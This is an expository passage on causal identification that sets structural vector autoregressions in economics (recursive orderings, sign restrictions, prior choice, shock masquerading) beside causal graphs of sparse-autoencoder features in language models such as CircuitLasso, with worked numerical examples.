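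The arrow from nationality adjectives to nouns has a fitted coefficient of 0.81 at its strongest lag. To test it, we can run Pythia twice on the same text and record the noun feature at a later position each time. The second run adds one unit of the nationality feature at the earlier position in the same layer. Read as a claim about circuitry, the fitted model predicts that the noun feature will rise by up to 0.81. The true change is zero, apart from rounding. Any other result means the patching code has a fault. Possible faults include patching one layer too low and letting the model generate new words. The patch can also affect the layer above, and any change measured there in the same run is a real effect.

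Edges within one position need more care. Adding feature i's direction to a vector and passing the result through the encoder again usually changes the readings of other features, because the directions overlap. This is leakage in the measuring device and involves no computation by the network. With 3,072 features in 768 dimensions there is a minimum amount of it. If a linear encoder reads each feature's own direction as 1, its root-mean-square reading of that direction on the other features is at least

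√((3072/768 − 1)/3071) ≈ 0.031

That is before any filter sets small activations to zero. The arrow from the month to the full date had a coefficient of 0.02. Overlap alone could produce arrows of that size. Researchers can calculate the overlap exactly from the encoder and decoder and compare it with the fitted M.

A researcher can also use the known zeros to test an estimator without patching, by fitting one model to features from layers 8 and 9 together and allowing arrows in every direction. Any arrow within a layer or from layer 9 back to layer 8 is wrong as circuitry. The share of these arrows among those the method reports with confidence is a lower bound on its error rate.

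When the model generates the text itself, the test needs two versions. In the first, the researcher patches the early feature and lets the model continue with the same random draws as in the unpatched run. In the second, the researcher applies the same patch but forces the model to continue with the original words. Any later change at the patched layer in the first version should disappear in the second, because the patch can affect that layer later in the text only by changing the words.

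## Fixing the causal order in advance

The oldest way to choose among the rotations of H is to decide beforehand which variables can affect which within a period. In what economists call a recursive ordering, such as Sims's list of his six series, each variable can affect only those listed after it within a period. The method always produces exactly one H, but whether that H is meaningful depends on the reasons for the order.

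### How an order determines H

A recursive ordering puts zeros in H. The first variable responds only to the first shock, the second variable to the first two shocks, and so on. With n variables this makes n(n−1)/2 zeros, exactly the number of equations that the covariance matrix S fails to supply. The Cholesky factorization then fills in the remaining entries. In the example with two forecast errors of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, putting variable 1 first leads to three steps:

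1. Only shock 1 moves variable 1, so its effect must be √1 = 1.
2. The covariance of 0.5 can come only from shock 1, so shock 1 moves variable 2 by 0.5/1 = 0.5.
3. Shock 1 accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of variable 2's variance. Shock 2 must supply the other 0.75, so it moves variable 2 by √0.75, or about 0.87.

The first shock therefore has effects (1, 0.5) on the two variables. If variable 2 is placed first instead, its shock has effects (0.5, 1), and variable 1's shock moves variable 1 by 0.87 and does not affect variable 2. The procedure is equivalent to a chain of regressions in which the analyst regresses each forecast error on the ones earlier in the list and treats the residual as a new shock.

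Four variables have 24 possible orders and Sims's six variables have 720, and every order fits S equally well. For the 3,072 features that Song and colleagues fitted to Pythia, the number of orders has more than 9,000 digits.

An economist who wants to identify only the interest-rate shock has to decide which variables come before the interest rate, but does not have to specify the full causal order. Suppose the variables are output growth, inflation and the interest rate, with the interest rate last. The interest-rate shock is what remains after regressing the interest rate's forecast error on those of the other two variables. This remainder is the same whichever of the two comes first.

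### The interest rate after output and prices

Most work on monetary policy shocks used this shortcut. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (1999), in *Monetary Policy Shocks*, write the central bank's behaviour as

i_t = f(Ω_t) + σ e_t

where i_t is the policy interest rate, Ω_t is the information the bank looks at, f is a linear rule, and e_t is the policy shock, with σ as its standard deviation. They assume that e_t is uncorrelated with everything in Ω_t. If so, an ordinary regression of the rate on Ω_t recovers the rule, and the residuals are the shocks. When Ω_t contains this period's output and prices, the assumption also means that output and prices respond to a policy surprise only with a lag.

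They wanted to use the shocks to choose among competing models of the economy. The method is to run the same policy surprise in each model and discard those whose response does not match the estimates. The estimates they survey broadly agree. After a surprise tightening, short-term interest rates rise, while output, employment and profits fall. Prices respond very slowly and wages fall a little. Policy shocks account for only a modest share of the fluctuations in output.

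Christiano and colleagues admit that the timing assumption is controversial, but point out that the alternatives are debatable too, such as assuming that the central bank does not look at current output or prices. They also suggest dropping any measure of policy shocks whose estimated effects contradict every model under comparison. They state this rule openly, and it is a sensible way to remove absurd results, but it makes agreement among the estimates weaker evidence, because those that remain will look somewhat alike even if the timing assumption is false.

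Kilian finds it implausible that a policy surprise has no effect on output within a quarter. With monthly data, this assumption would have to hold for only a month, but the United States has no official monthly GDP figure. The usual substitute, industrial production, covers only a fraction of the economy and is not what the central bank mainly watches.

Some orders have much better support, from evidence outside the model. In a monthly model of the oil market, Kilian puts oil production first, world economic activity second and the oil price third. This implies that producers do not adjust output to demand within the month, and evidence from individual wells in Texas supports that claim. In related work, daily data on economic news backed the assumption that the American economy does not move the oil price within the month.

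### Cooley and LeRoy's objection

Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, argued that users of vector autoregressions were drawing causal conclusions from orders they had chosen for convenience. Leaving out the lags, their example is a pair of equations for money m and income y:

m = θy + e_1
y = γm + e_2

Here e_1 is a decision to supply more money and e_2 is a disturbance to income. Solving the two equations gives m = (e_1 + θe_2)/(1 − θγ). An analyst who puts money first treats this whole quantity as the money shock. But money can be unexpectedly high either because the central bank issued more of it or because a rise in income increased it. Income behaves differently in the two cases, so a money surprise has no single effect on income unless θ is zero. Putting money first is the same as assuming that θ is zero.

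Cooley and LeRoy distinguished two ways to use a model. An analyst who only wants to summarize correlations or make forecasts may pick any causal order, since all orders give the same forecasts. An analyst who wants to know the effect of an intervention has to defend the order with theory, because different orders give different answers. Cooley and LeRoy complained that economists picked an order without defending it and then interpreted the results as effects of interventions.

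It is tempting to let the lags choose the order. If past income does not help forecast money, perhaps money comes first. Sims had used a test of this kind in 1972 to argue that regressions of income on money have a causal interpretation. With lags in the model, the weight on past income in the money forecast is

(θβ_22 + β_12)/(1 − θγ)

where β_22 is the direct effect of past income on present income and β_12 is its direct effect on money. If θ = 0.5, β_22 = 0.4 and β_12 = −0.2, the weight is zero, although income moves money within the period. If θ is zero and β_12 is not, the test finds that income forecasts money even though putting money first would be correct. So the test can mislead in both directions about the order within a period. A researcher who ordered features within a layer by which ones forecast which at the next token would make the same mistake.

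### What a false order does to the estimates

Canova and Pina (1998), in *Monetary Policy Misspecification in VAR Models*, built an artificial economy in which they knew every effect, to see how much a wrong causal order distorts the estimates. The economy has households, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank. It is driven by shocks to technology, preferences, government spending and monetary policy, each of which moves every variable within the quarter. Canova and Pina simulated 150 quarters of data under each of two policy rules, then estimated recursive SVARs with the variables ordered as output, inflation, the interest rate and money.

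Under one rule, the central bank raised the interest rate by 0.5 for each unit of inflation and by 0.1 for each unit of output. Under the other, it ignored both and responded to money. The recursive model gave nearly the same estimates for both economies, with significantly negative responses to output and inflation, which would mean that the bank cut rates when either rose.

A two-variable case shows how the estimated policy response can have the wrong sign. Suppose an inflation shock raises inflation by 1, and the bank responds by raising the rate by 0.5. A policy shock raises the rate by 1 and lowers inflation by 1 in the same quarter. An economist who puts inflation first assumes that the policy shock has no effect on inflation within the quarter, and estimates the bank's response by regressing the rate on inflation. The covariance is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = −0.5 and the variance of inflation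 is 2, so the estimated response is −0.25 when the true one is 0.5. The residual, which the economist would call the policy shock, is 0.75 times the inflation shock plus 0.75 times the true policy shock.

In the artificial economy where the bank responded to money, the recursive model's estimates of the policy shocks had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true shocks. The correlation was 0.96 under a scheme that let the interest rate respond to money instead of output and inflation. In the recursive model's estimates for that economy, output also rose after a tightening, although it truly fell. In both economies, policy shocks caused around 90% of the movement in interest rates, but the model's estimates put their share at a negligible level.

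The results were much the same with 600 quarters of data, and they did not change when Canova and Pina gave the recursive model the exact covariance matrix instead of an estimate. They compare the false zeros to omitted variables in a regression. The model leaves the policy shock out of the equations for output and inflation, so the remaining coefficients pick up its effects.

This is good evidence about what happens when the order is wrong, but it doesn't show that the order is wrong for the United States. Real prices and production may well adjust more slowly than they do in this model economy, which Canova and Pina concede nobody would take as a literal description of the data. They add that the method would not necessarily work even if prices were slow, because prices that respond slowly to every shock don't help distinguish one shock from another. Wolf's later work with model economies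 suggests that the failure is milder and that zero restrictions mostly make economists understate short-run effects.

### Trying several orders, or none

Many economists respond to these doubts by re-estimating the model under other orders. If the impulse responses are similar, they trust the results. If not, they treat the spread as a range that contains the truth. Kilian objects that it is odd to be sure the variables form a causal chain but have no idea which one. Different orders give similar responses when the forecast errors are nearly uncorrelated, which can happen even when every shock moves every variable, as in the market where the effects on price and quantity cancelled.

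Kilian, Plante and Richter (2022), in *Macroeconomic Responses to Uncertainty Shocks*, prove by counterexample that comparing responses across orders neither validates them nor, in general, bounds the true response. In the rotation example, if shock 1 is scaled to raise variable 1 by one unit, its effect on variable 2 is 0.5 under one order and 0 under the other. In the 30° rotation, which fits the data equally well, the effect is 1, which is outside that range.

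In 1998 Pesaran and Shin proposed generalized impulse responses, which do not depend on the order in which the analyst lists the variables. To get the responses to a shock to variable j, the analyst divides column j of S by the standard deviation of variable j's forecast error. This gives (1, 0.5) for variable 1 and (0.5, 1) for variable 2.

Those are the answers from the two opposite orders. The method puts each variable first in turn, so it assumes that variable 2 has no effect on variable 1 within the period when it computes the response to variable 1, but that variable 2 moves variable 1 by 0.5 when it computes the response to variable 2. *Generalized impulse response analysis* (Kim, 2013) calls these identifying assumptions extreme and shows that they contradict each other unless the forecast errors are uncorrelated.

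The two sets of responses cannot both belong to one H. If they did, each variable would have variance 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and their covariance would be 1, for a correlation of 0.8, but the data have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The error grows with the number of variables. If every pair of 3,072 features had a correlation of 0.1, the combined responses would imply a variance for each feature about 32 times the true one.

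A generalized response is useful for forecasting. If variable 1 is one standard deviation above its forecast, variable 2 will on average be 0.5 above its own. The response is a fair summary of which features tend to be active together, but it does not predict what would happen if someone changed variable 1.

### Layer order in a transformer

A transformer's architecture fixes the order of its layers, so any effect between a feature at layer 8 and one at layer 9 runs from the former to the latter. This ordering is more secure than the timing assumptions economists rely on.

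But knowing which direction an effect would run is not evidence that the effect exists. In the earlier example, a quantity a at layer 7 feeds two features, f = a + u and g = a + v. If g is moved up to layer 9, a regression of g on f still gives a coefficient of 0.5. An effect of f on g would fit the layer order, but changing u, the part of f that does not come from a, would not change g.

Economists face the same problem with small countries. They often assume, plausibly, that Canada's economy has no effect on American interest rates. But Kilian warns that a common factor may drive both economies, so the estimate of how much American rates affect Canada can be wrong even if the assumed direction is right.

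Layer order also leaves the features within a layer unordered. The computation graph has no edges within a layer, so a researcher who wants only the effects between layers doesn't need an order there, provided they use the right calculation. Suppose f and g are now both at layer 8, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5, and a layer-9 feature h equals f + g. Regressing h on both gives each a coefficient of 1, whatever their order. In a Cholesky impulse response with f ordered first, raising f by one unit raises h by 1.5, because g rises by 0.5 along with f. For circuitry, the regression coefficient is the right measure here, because a patch that raises f by one unit leaves g unchanged and raises h by 1.

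### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, built a method on this known order. CircuitLasso records the activations at chosen locations in the network, lines the locations up in the order of computation, and regresses the components at each location on those at earlier ones. With X for the matrix of activations and A for the matrix of arrow weights, it minimises

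‖X − A′X‖² + λ‖A‖_1

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, the lasso penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes weak weights to exactly zero. A is block upper triangular, so every weight within a location or from a later location to an earlier one is fixed at zero.

CircuitLasso takes the causal order from the architecture, so fitting determines which of the permitted arrows are present but not their direction. In the concept graphs that Meherab and colleagues fitted, the direction of an arrow could depend on the units of the features. Yin and colleagues point out that this kind of error cannot arise in CircuitLasso.

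They tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, using 16 synthetic tasks and a more realistic one in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, and with EAP-ig, a refined version. They scored the methods by structural Hamming distance, here the number of missed edges plus the number of spurious ones.

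| Method | Mean errors, all 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Share of errors that are missed edges, synthetic tasks | True edges found, synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 81% | 43% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 75% | 50% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 72% | 33% |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that the two methods' accuracy is statistically equivalent. A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors than the linear one, averaging 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long.

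The error counts look small partly because the circuits are small. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 edges in all, so a method that reported no edges would average 3.3 errors on them. CircuitLasso averages 2.3, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. In four of the 16 tasks, CircuitLasso found none of the true edges. It reported only seven spurious edges, all in two tasks. Judging from the overall averages, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each make about 16 errors on the more realistic task, and EAP makes about 12. So an edge that CircuitLasso reports on these small models is more likely right than wrong, but a missing edge is only weak evidence that none exists.

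### Hunger, eating and "-self" in GPT-2 Small

Yin and colleagues then turned to SAE features. They used dictionaries of 32,768 features for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, so one pair of layers has about a billion possible edges, and patching every edge would take a great deal of compute. They ran the model on 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not, averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence, and regressed each layer's features on those of the layer just below.

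There are almost four times as many predictors as sentences, so without a penalty infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well. The penalty selects among them for a small total. This is another identifying assumption, and it has little to do with how GPT-2 works.

To draw a graph, they picked features in the last layer that helped predict the grammaticality label and traced the strongest arrows down from them. These starting features included ones for words ending in "-self", hunger or thirst, tiredness, and closing punctuation. The label regression used to choose them is weak. It classified 72.8% of test sentences correctly, but a version with a penalty strong enough to shrink its weights to almost nothing still classified 69.1% correctly.

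Some arrows are easy to believe. A "-self" feature appears in every layer from 8 to 12, each linked to the next, as one would expect if the residual stream carries the concept upward. The arrows between hunger and eating features are odd. One runs from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10, and Yin and colleagues offer it as a case of cause and effect. Another runs from eating in layer 8 to the same hunger feature in layer 9, which they say looks reversed, since people usually get hungry before they eat.

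If a text mentions hunger and eating together, and the network represents both in every layer, a regression can find arrows from hunger to eating and from eating to hunger, depending on which features it picks from which layers. The second arrow makes the first less convincing, and neither is evidence about what makes people eat. Either could still be a real step in the network's computation, since a representation of eating at layer 8 could help build one of hunger at layer 9. Establishing that takes a patching experiment.

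They call one further arrow spurious, from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, and attribute it to sentences in which the two ideas occur together, such as "He said that himself was hungry." The "-self" feature is active only at the word "himself". If the hunger feature is active at "hungry", as its label suggests, then the arrow runs from a later word to an earlier one, and attention in GPT-2 can't carry information in that direction. Averaging over tokens hid this problem. A regression that kept the positions separate could rule out such arrows in advance, just as the block-triangular form rules out arrows from higher layers to lower ones.

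### How far the feature graph holds up

Yin and colleagues removed features from GPT-2 itself and found that the ones in their graph account for the model's judgements about as well as those chosen by SHIFT, a method based on interventions. They tested individual arrows only by setting weights to zero in the fitted regression, which cannot show that the arrows match causal effects in GPT-2.

They also used the method to remove gender bias from classifiers that predict a person's profession from a short biography. They ranked the features of a single layer by how well each predicted the profession, then deleted by hand the ones related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and accuracy after retraining was 96.9%, compared with 96.0% for SHIFT. The result is useful for finding features, but it doesn't involve causal arrows between them.

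Yin and colleagues claim to recover a "dependency skeleton", a sparse map of the strongest links, and they use the weights only to rank those links, not as exact causal effects. Activations are deterministic, so the error term in their equation is whatever a linear formula misses, and they do not assume that it is independent of the predictors. They also acknowledge that the regression leaves out influences carried by the residual stream and the SAE's reconstruction errors.

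They describe this map as conservative because the penalty removes weak links, whether those come from omitted causes or from small real effects. But it keeps strong links, including those produced by a strong shared cause. The map is therefore much less conservative about which features affect others than about which features are associated.

### Re-ordering features and adding skipped layers

A researcher who has fitted an ordered model to features can check how much of the graph came from the order by refitting the model under other defensible orders. In a transformer, these all keep the layers in sequence and differ only within a layer. There are far too many to try them all, but reversing the original order within each layer and trying a few hundred random within-layer orders would be informative.

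Reversing the order of features in a ready-made dictionary, such as the one Song and colleagues used for Gemma, reverses every same-token arrow, so only the strength of a link can be informative. A link that vanishes under half the orders probably depended on which other features came before it. As with the economists' reorderings, such disagreement is a good reason to distrust a link, but a link can appear under every order and still be wrong.

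Arrows between layers need a different check, because reordering the features of the layer below does not change the weights in a regression on that whole layer. A shared cause in an earlier layer can produce a false arrow, so the check is to add the layers that the regression skipped. In the example where a at layer 7 feeds f at layer 8 and g at layer 9, adding a to the regression of g on f reduces the weight on f from 0.5 to zero. CircuitLasso already includes all earlier locations for neurons and attention heads, but it uses only consecutive layers for SAE features, so the check still has to be done there.

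The arrow from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10 would be a good one to test first. The eating feature in layer 8 is an obvious candidate for a shared cause, since the graph links it to hunger in layer 9 and the residual stream could carry it to layer 10. If the weight on hunger disappears when the layer 8 feature is added as a predictor, that weight probably reflected the earlier eating feature rather than an effect of hunger.

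Such a result would also show that the dictionary or the linear formula misses something. Everything layer 8 contributes to layer 10 passes through the layer-9 vectors, so if the layer-9 features captured those vectors fully and the relationship were linear, layer 8 would add nothing.

Controls work only as well as the researcher can measure them. If the recorded version of a contains independent noise with a quarter of a's variance, the weight on f falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, so a third of the false effect remains. When features in neighbouring layers are nearly identical, the lasso may also keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Refitting on random subsets of the sentences would show how often that happens.

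Which layers to add to the regression depends on the question. Layers below the supposed cause can contain shared causes, so a researcher should normally include them. Layers between the cause and the effect carry the cause's influence. If a layer-5 feature acts on layer 8 entirely through layers 6 and 7, including those two layers would give the feature a weight of zero, even though patching it would change layer 8.

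## Restricting the signs of effects

A recursive ordering sets some of the effects within a period to exactly zero. Many economists who doubt those zeros are still fairly sure about the direction of some effects. For instance, they don't expect a surprise rise in the interest rate to push inflation up, even if they can't say how far or how soon inflation will fall. Faust (1998), Canova and De Nicoló (2002) and Uhlig (2005) built an identification method on this kind of knowledge. A sign restriction assumes the direction of an effect but not its size. The method keeps every impact matrix H that fits the data and has the assumed signs.

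Uhlig defined a monetary tightening as a shock that, for six months, raises the federal funds rate and lowers the general price level, commodity prices and bank reserves. He left the response of output unrestricted because he wanted to estimate it. In most of the models that satisfied these restrictions, output rose after a tightening, which contradicted the estimates from recursive orderings.

### Drawing rotations and checking signs

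Fry and Pagan (2010), in *Sign Restrictions in Structural Vector Autoregressions*, explain how the search works:

1. Estimate the reduced form and take the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix S. Any order of the variables will do, because the factor is only a starting point.
2. Fill an n-by-n table with random numbers from a normal distribution and extract an orthogonal matrix from it by a standard factorization.
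3. Multiply the Cholesky factor by that matrix to get a candidate H.
4. Keep the candidate if its signs are right, discard it otherwise, and draw again.

Canova and De Nicoló used a grid of angles instead of random draws. Using American data on output, inflation and the interest rate, Fry and Pagan show two draws that fit the data exactly. One satisfies the sign restrictions, and the other fails because its supposed interest-rate shock raises output and inflation.

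In the example with two forecast errors of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, let variable 1 be a price and variable 2 a quantity. A rise in demand should raise both, while a change in supply should move them in opposite directions. The table shows how much shock 1 changes variable 2 when the shock is scaled to raise variable 1 by one unit.

| Assumption | Rotations that pass | Effect of shock 1 on variable 2 |
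|---|---|---|
| None | −90° to 90° | Any number |
| Shock 1 raises both variables | −30° to 90° | Anything above 0 |
| Shock 2 also moves them in opposite directions | 0° to 60° | 0.5 to 2 |

The assumption about shock 2 narrows the range for shock 1 because the two shocks must be uncorrelated and together reproduce S. Putting variable 1 first in a recursive order gives the lower end, 0.5. Under the same assumptions, the relative effect of shock 2 can still be any negative number. More data would give more precise estimates of the ends of shock 1's range, 0.5 and 2, but would not bring them closer together.

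### Mixtures that pass the test

Wolf (2020), in *SVAR (Mis-)Identification and the Real Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks*, showed that Uhlig's restrictions are not enough to identify monetary policy shocks, even though in standard theory only monetary policy moves the interest rate and inflation in opposite directions. He examined what each identification method would find with unlimited data from artificial economies whose workings he knew.

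His simplest economy has three equations. With a policy response of 1.5 to inflation and 0.5 to output, a slope of 0.2 and shocks of equal volatility, they are

output = −(interest rate) + demand shock

inflation = 0.2 × output − supply shock

interest rate = 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output + policy shock

Expectations drop out because every shock lasts one period. Solving the equations gives these responses:

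| Shock | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy tightening of 1 | −0.56 | −0.11 | +0.56 |
| Demand shock of 1 | +0.56 | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Supply shock of 1 | +0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Demand shock of 1 with supply shock of 0.3 | +0.81 | −0.14 | +0.19 |

Neither the demand shock nor the supply shock passes Uhlig's test alone, since each moves inflation and the interest rate in the same direction. Their mixture does pass, and it looks like a tightening that raises output, although a real tightening lowers it. Any supply shock between 0.13 and 0.53 would give a mixture that passes. Once divided by 1.04 to give it variance 1, the mixture is a legitimate candidate for a structural shock, and nothing in the three series can show that it is a mixture.

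Wolf calls this masquerading. He found it again in the Smets-Wouters model, a much larger model of the American economy with seven shocks, even when he imposed the signs for six quarters. A tightening in that model initially lowers output by about 0.22, but the identified set includes both rises and falls. The three series are nearly enough to recover the policy shock, so the problem comes mostly from the restrictions. Economists often check that no other single shock has the pattern they assume, but they also need to check that no combination of other shocks does.

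### Assumptions that exclude the mixtures

The mixture in the table raises output by 4.1 for each unit it raises the interest rate. Both of its components raise output but move the interest rate in opposite directions, so the output effect is large relative to the interest-rate effect. Wolf shows that even a moderate limit on this ratio rules out most such mixtures in the Smets-Wouters model.

Recursive orderings set the ratio to zero, which removes them too. In Wolf's view, this is why the older studies got the sign of the output response right. The zero restriction also makes those studies understate the fall in output over the first few quarters. They overstate it later because the supposed policy shock partly consists of supply shocks, whose effects last much longer.

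Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez (2019) restricted the central bank's rule instead. They required the bank to raise the rate when output or inflation rises. To see why this works, suppose an economist takes the mixture above for the policy shock. The policy rule that goes with it is

interest rate = 0.3 × inflation − 1.06 × output + (supposed policy shock)

A central bank following this rule would cut rates in a boom. Requiring a positive coefficient on output excludes the mixture without directly assuming anything about how output responds to policy. In the Smets-Wouters model, this restriction left mostly negative output responses, much as it had in real data. Wolf found that outside instruments also did well in the model. He concludes that one ordinary model can account for the whole disagreement among methods, and that the true effects are probably somewhat larger than the recursive estimates.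 This is persuasive if the economy resembles such a model, but he does not test the methods on a very different kind of economy.

*What Can We Learn from Sign-Restricted VARs?* (Wolf, 2022) argues more generally that restrictions on structural elasticities can be highly informative. An elasticity, like a policy coefficient, is a direct effect and belongs to the matrix B_0. Most sign restrictions apply to H, whose entries also include indirect effects within the period.

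A ratio of two entries in H is easy to confuse with an elasticity. Baumeister and Hamilton (2024), in *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, list ten studies that estimated an elasticity by dividing one entry in a column of H by another. Suppose that a one-unit rise in the oil price lowers demand by 0.2 directly and lowers income by 0.4, and that each unit of lost income lowers demand by 0.5. A supply shock that raises the price by one unit then lowers the quantity by 0.2 directly and by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through income, for a total of 0.4. The ratio from H is therefore −0.4, twice the true elasticity of −0.2.

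### Medians and error bands

A sign-restricted study often ends with thousands of accepted models. Researchers usually plot the median response in each period, with a band around it containing 68% of the draws. Fry and Pagan object that the medians in different periods can come from different models.

In the two-variable example, no single model produces the plotted line of median responses. Suppose the lag coefficients are the same as before (0.5 on each variable's own past value and 0.4 from variable 1 to variable 2) and all rotations from 0° to 60° are equally likely. The median response of variable 2 to shock 1 is then 0.87 on impact, which is the response in the 30° model. One period later the median is 0.75, but the 30° model gives 0.78. The models near 19° and 49° do give 0.75 in that period, but their impact responses are 0.75 and 0.98.

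The gap is small in this case. With more variables, the medians for different shocks can also come from different models, and then the shocks may be correlated. A researcher can avoid this problem by plotting the accepted model whose responses are closest to the medians. Those responses are consistent with one another, but their closeness to the medians is no reason to think this model is truer than the rest.

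Baumeister and Hamilton make the more basic complaint that a 68% band leaves out the models near the edges of the identified set, which neither the data nor the signs justify. Every model in the set fits the data equally well and satisfies every stated restriction.

Results become fragile when few draws meet the criteria. In a well-known study of the oil market, Kilian and Murphy (2014) drew 5 million candidate models, of which 16 met all the criteria. They selected one in which a speculative demand shock immediately raises the oil price and has small effects on world economic activity. Baumeister and Hamilton reran the published code, changing only the random number generator's seed from 316 to 613. This time the same shock caused a large immediate drop in activity and a small rise in price.

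### The dispute over the uniform prior

Percentages of draws depend on how often the procedure draws each rotation. In Bayesian terms, these frequencies are a prior, or how plausible each value is judged to be before anyone looks at the data. The usual procedure draws all rotations with equal probability, which economists call the Haar prior. A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but its influence persists within an identified set because all values there fit the data equally well.

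Baumeister and Hamilton object that a prior that is neutral about angles can't be neutral about everything calculated from them, and nobody reports the angle. Over the range from 0.5 to 2, three priors that all sound neutral give different median effects. If all angles are equally likely, the median effect is 1 and 68% of draws lie between 0.65 and 1.55. If all values of the effect are equally likely, the median is 1.25. If all values of the inverse effect (units of variable 1 per unit of variable 2) are equally likely, the median effect is 0.8. Baumeister and Hamilton want researchers to state their beliefs about quantities such as supply elasticities and policy rules, and defend them with evidence from outside the data set.

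Wolf adds that the Haar prior favours volatile shocks. It gives all shocks the same chance of a large weight in a mixture, so the shocks with large effects dominate the responses. In the three-equation economy with equal volatilities, output falls after a tightening in about 51% of the accepted draws. That share drops to about 6% if the policy shock is a fifth as volatile as the others, and rises to about 93% if it is six times as volatile. The central bank's behaviour and the true sign of the effect are the same in all three cases, and the identified set always contains both signs. Wolf concludes that the prior contributed a lot to Uhlig's finding of rising output.

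Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) proposed a way to avoid choosing a single prior over rotations. As Baumeister and Hamilton explain it, the researcher considers every possible prior and reports the range of average effects they produce. In large samples that range is the identified set, so in the two-variable example the researcher would report "0.5 to 2", with no preferred value inside. The drawback is that the ranges can be very wide.

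*Exact identification, robust inference, and shock masquerading in sign-restricted SVARs* (Huh and Kim, 2026) combines this approach with direct draws of the structural coefficients and reports tighter bounds and less masquerading. Any extra tightness presumably comes from the ranges of coefficients the method can draw, so those ranges would need their own defence.

Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025) defend the Haar prior in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*. They point out that economists usually care about many responses together, such as whether output and inflation fall at the same time. They prove that the Haar prior is the only prior over rotations that treats all complete sets of responses in the identified set equally.

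In an earlier version of their paper, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2022) illustrate this with two variables. The four entries of H are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and the matrices that fit the data form two circles there. The Haar prior gives equal probability to arcs of equal length. Arias et al. agree that no prior can make every individual response uniform, and show that forcing one response to be uniform distorts another. Results under the Haar prior also don't depend on the order or units of the variables.

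This is the best argument for the Haar prior when the question concerns the whole pattern of responses, but it doesn't help much when the question is about one number. Arias and colleagues also accept that a researcher who wants to be neutral about elasticities would need a different prior over rotations.

Inoue and Kilian (2026), in *When Is the Use of Gaussian-Inverse Wishart-Haar Priors Appropriate?*, reply that the prior often makes little practical difference. If the identified set is narrow, every prior gives nearly the same estimate. In the working-paper version, Inoue and Kilian (2024) compare a quantity known to lie between −2.5 and 2.5 with one known to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. With a lopsided prior, the reported average can be wrong by almost 5 for the wide range, but by no more than 0.1 for the narrow one. They propose measuring the distance from the reported estimate to the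 farther end of the set and asking whether an error of that size would matter.

Uhlig's original model does badly by this measure because its identified set is very wide. The concern is much smaller once economists add narrative restrictions, which are assumptions about particular dates, such as that the Federal Reserve tightened unexpectedly in October 1979. Inoue and Kilian also stress that the set's width depends on the data as well as the assumptions. In the two-variable example, the same sign restrictions give a range of 0.9 to 1.1 if the correlation is 0.9, and 0.1 to 10 if it is 0.1.

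A narrow identified set determines the approximate size of an effect but not always its sign. Even if we know that the set runs exactly from −0.05 to 0.05, the probability that the effect is positive can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the prior.

Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, propose that researchers simulate the prior on the responses and publish it. They argue that critics have examined the prior for one fixed covariance matrix, whereas researchers start out uncertain about the covariance too. They found nothing absurd in four published models. In a model of the oil market, though, the prior favoured large and lasting effects of supply disruptions, a bias against the now common view that demand matters more, and readers would want to know about it. But as data accumulate, the uncertainty about the covariance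 shrinks, and the prior that the critics examined determines how probability is distributed within the identified set.

The latest exchange concerns a 2018 example in which Baumeister and Hamilton imposed no sign restrictions, kept every draw, and scaled the policy shock to raise the interest rate by a quarter of a point. Output appeared more likely to rise than to fall, which they attributed to the prior over rotations. *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner, 2026) attributes it to the scaling instead. Scaling the shock to raise the rate also fixes the shock's sign. The output responses are symmetric around zero until the sign is fixed, and then tilt towards a rise because the forecast errors for output and the interest rate are positively correlated. When Arias and colleagues set that correlation to zero, the tilt vanished. They propose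 a scaling that fixes the size of the rate change but not its direction.

The two-variable example reproduces the result. If a researcher keeps all draws and scales shock 1 to raise variable 1, variable 2 rises in two-thirds of them. If the correlation were zero, it would rise in half of them. So Arias and colleagues are right that the correlation causes the tilt toward a rise.

But their alternative scaling restores symmetry by pooling tightenings with easings. Reversing a shock's sign doesn't change whether it moves two variables in the same direction, and shock 1 still does so in two-thirds of the draws. Someone who wants to know what a tightening does to output has to reverse the sign of the easings, which brings the asymmetry back. Baumeister and Hamilton are still right on the narrower point that the two-thirds figure depends on treating all angles as equally likely, since another prior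 could produce any share.

### Signs for arrows between features

Song and colleagues, Meherab and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues do not restrict the signs of their arrows. If anyone has applied sign restrictions to a feature graph, the result is not widely known, so the case for trying them has to rest on how the method works rather than on past results.

A language model's weights provide a source of signs that economists lack. Suppose feature f is at layer 8 and feature g is at layer 9. Raising f by one unit adds f's decoder direction to the residual stream, which carries it to layer 9. There, g's encoder takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries. The dot product of f's decoder direction and g's encoder weights therefore gives the change in g's input along this direct path, including its sign.

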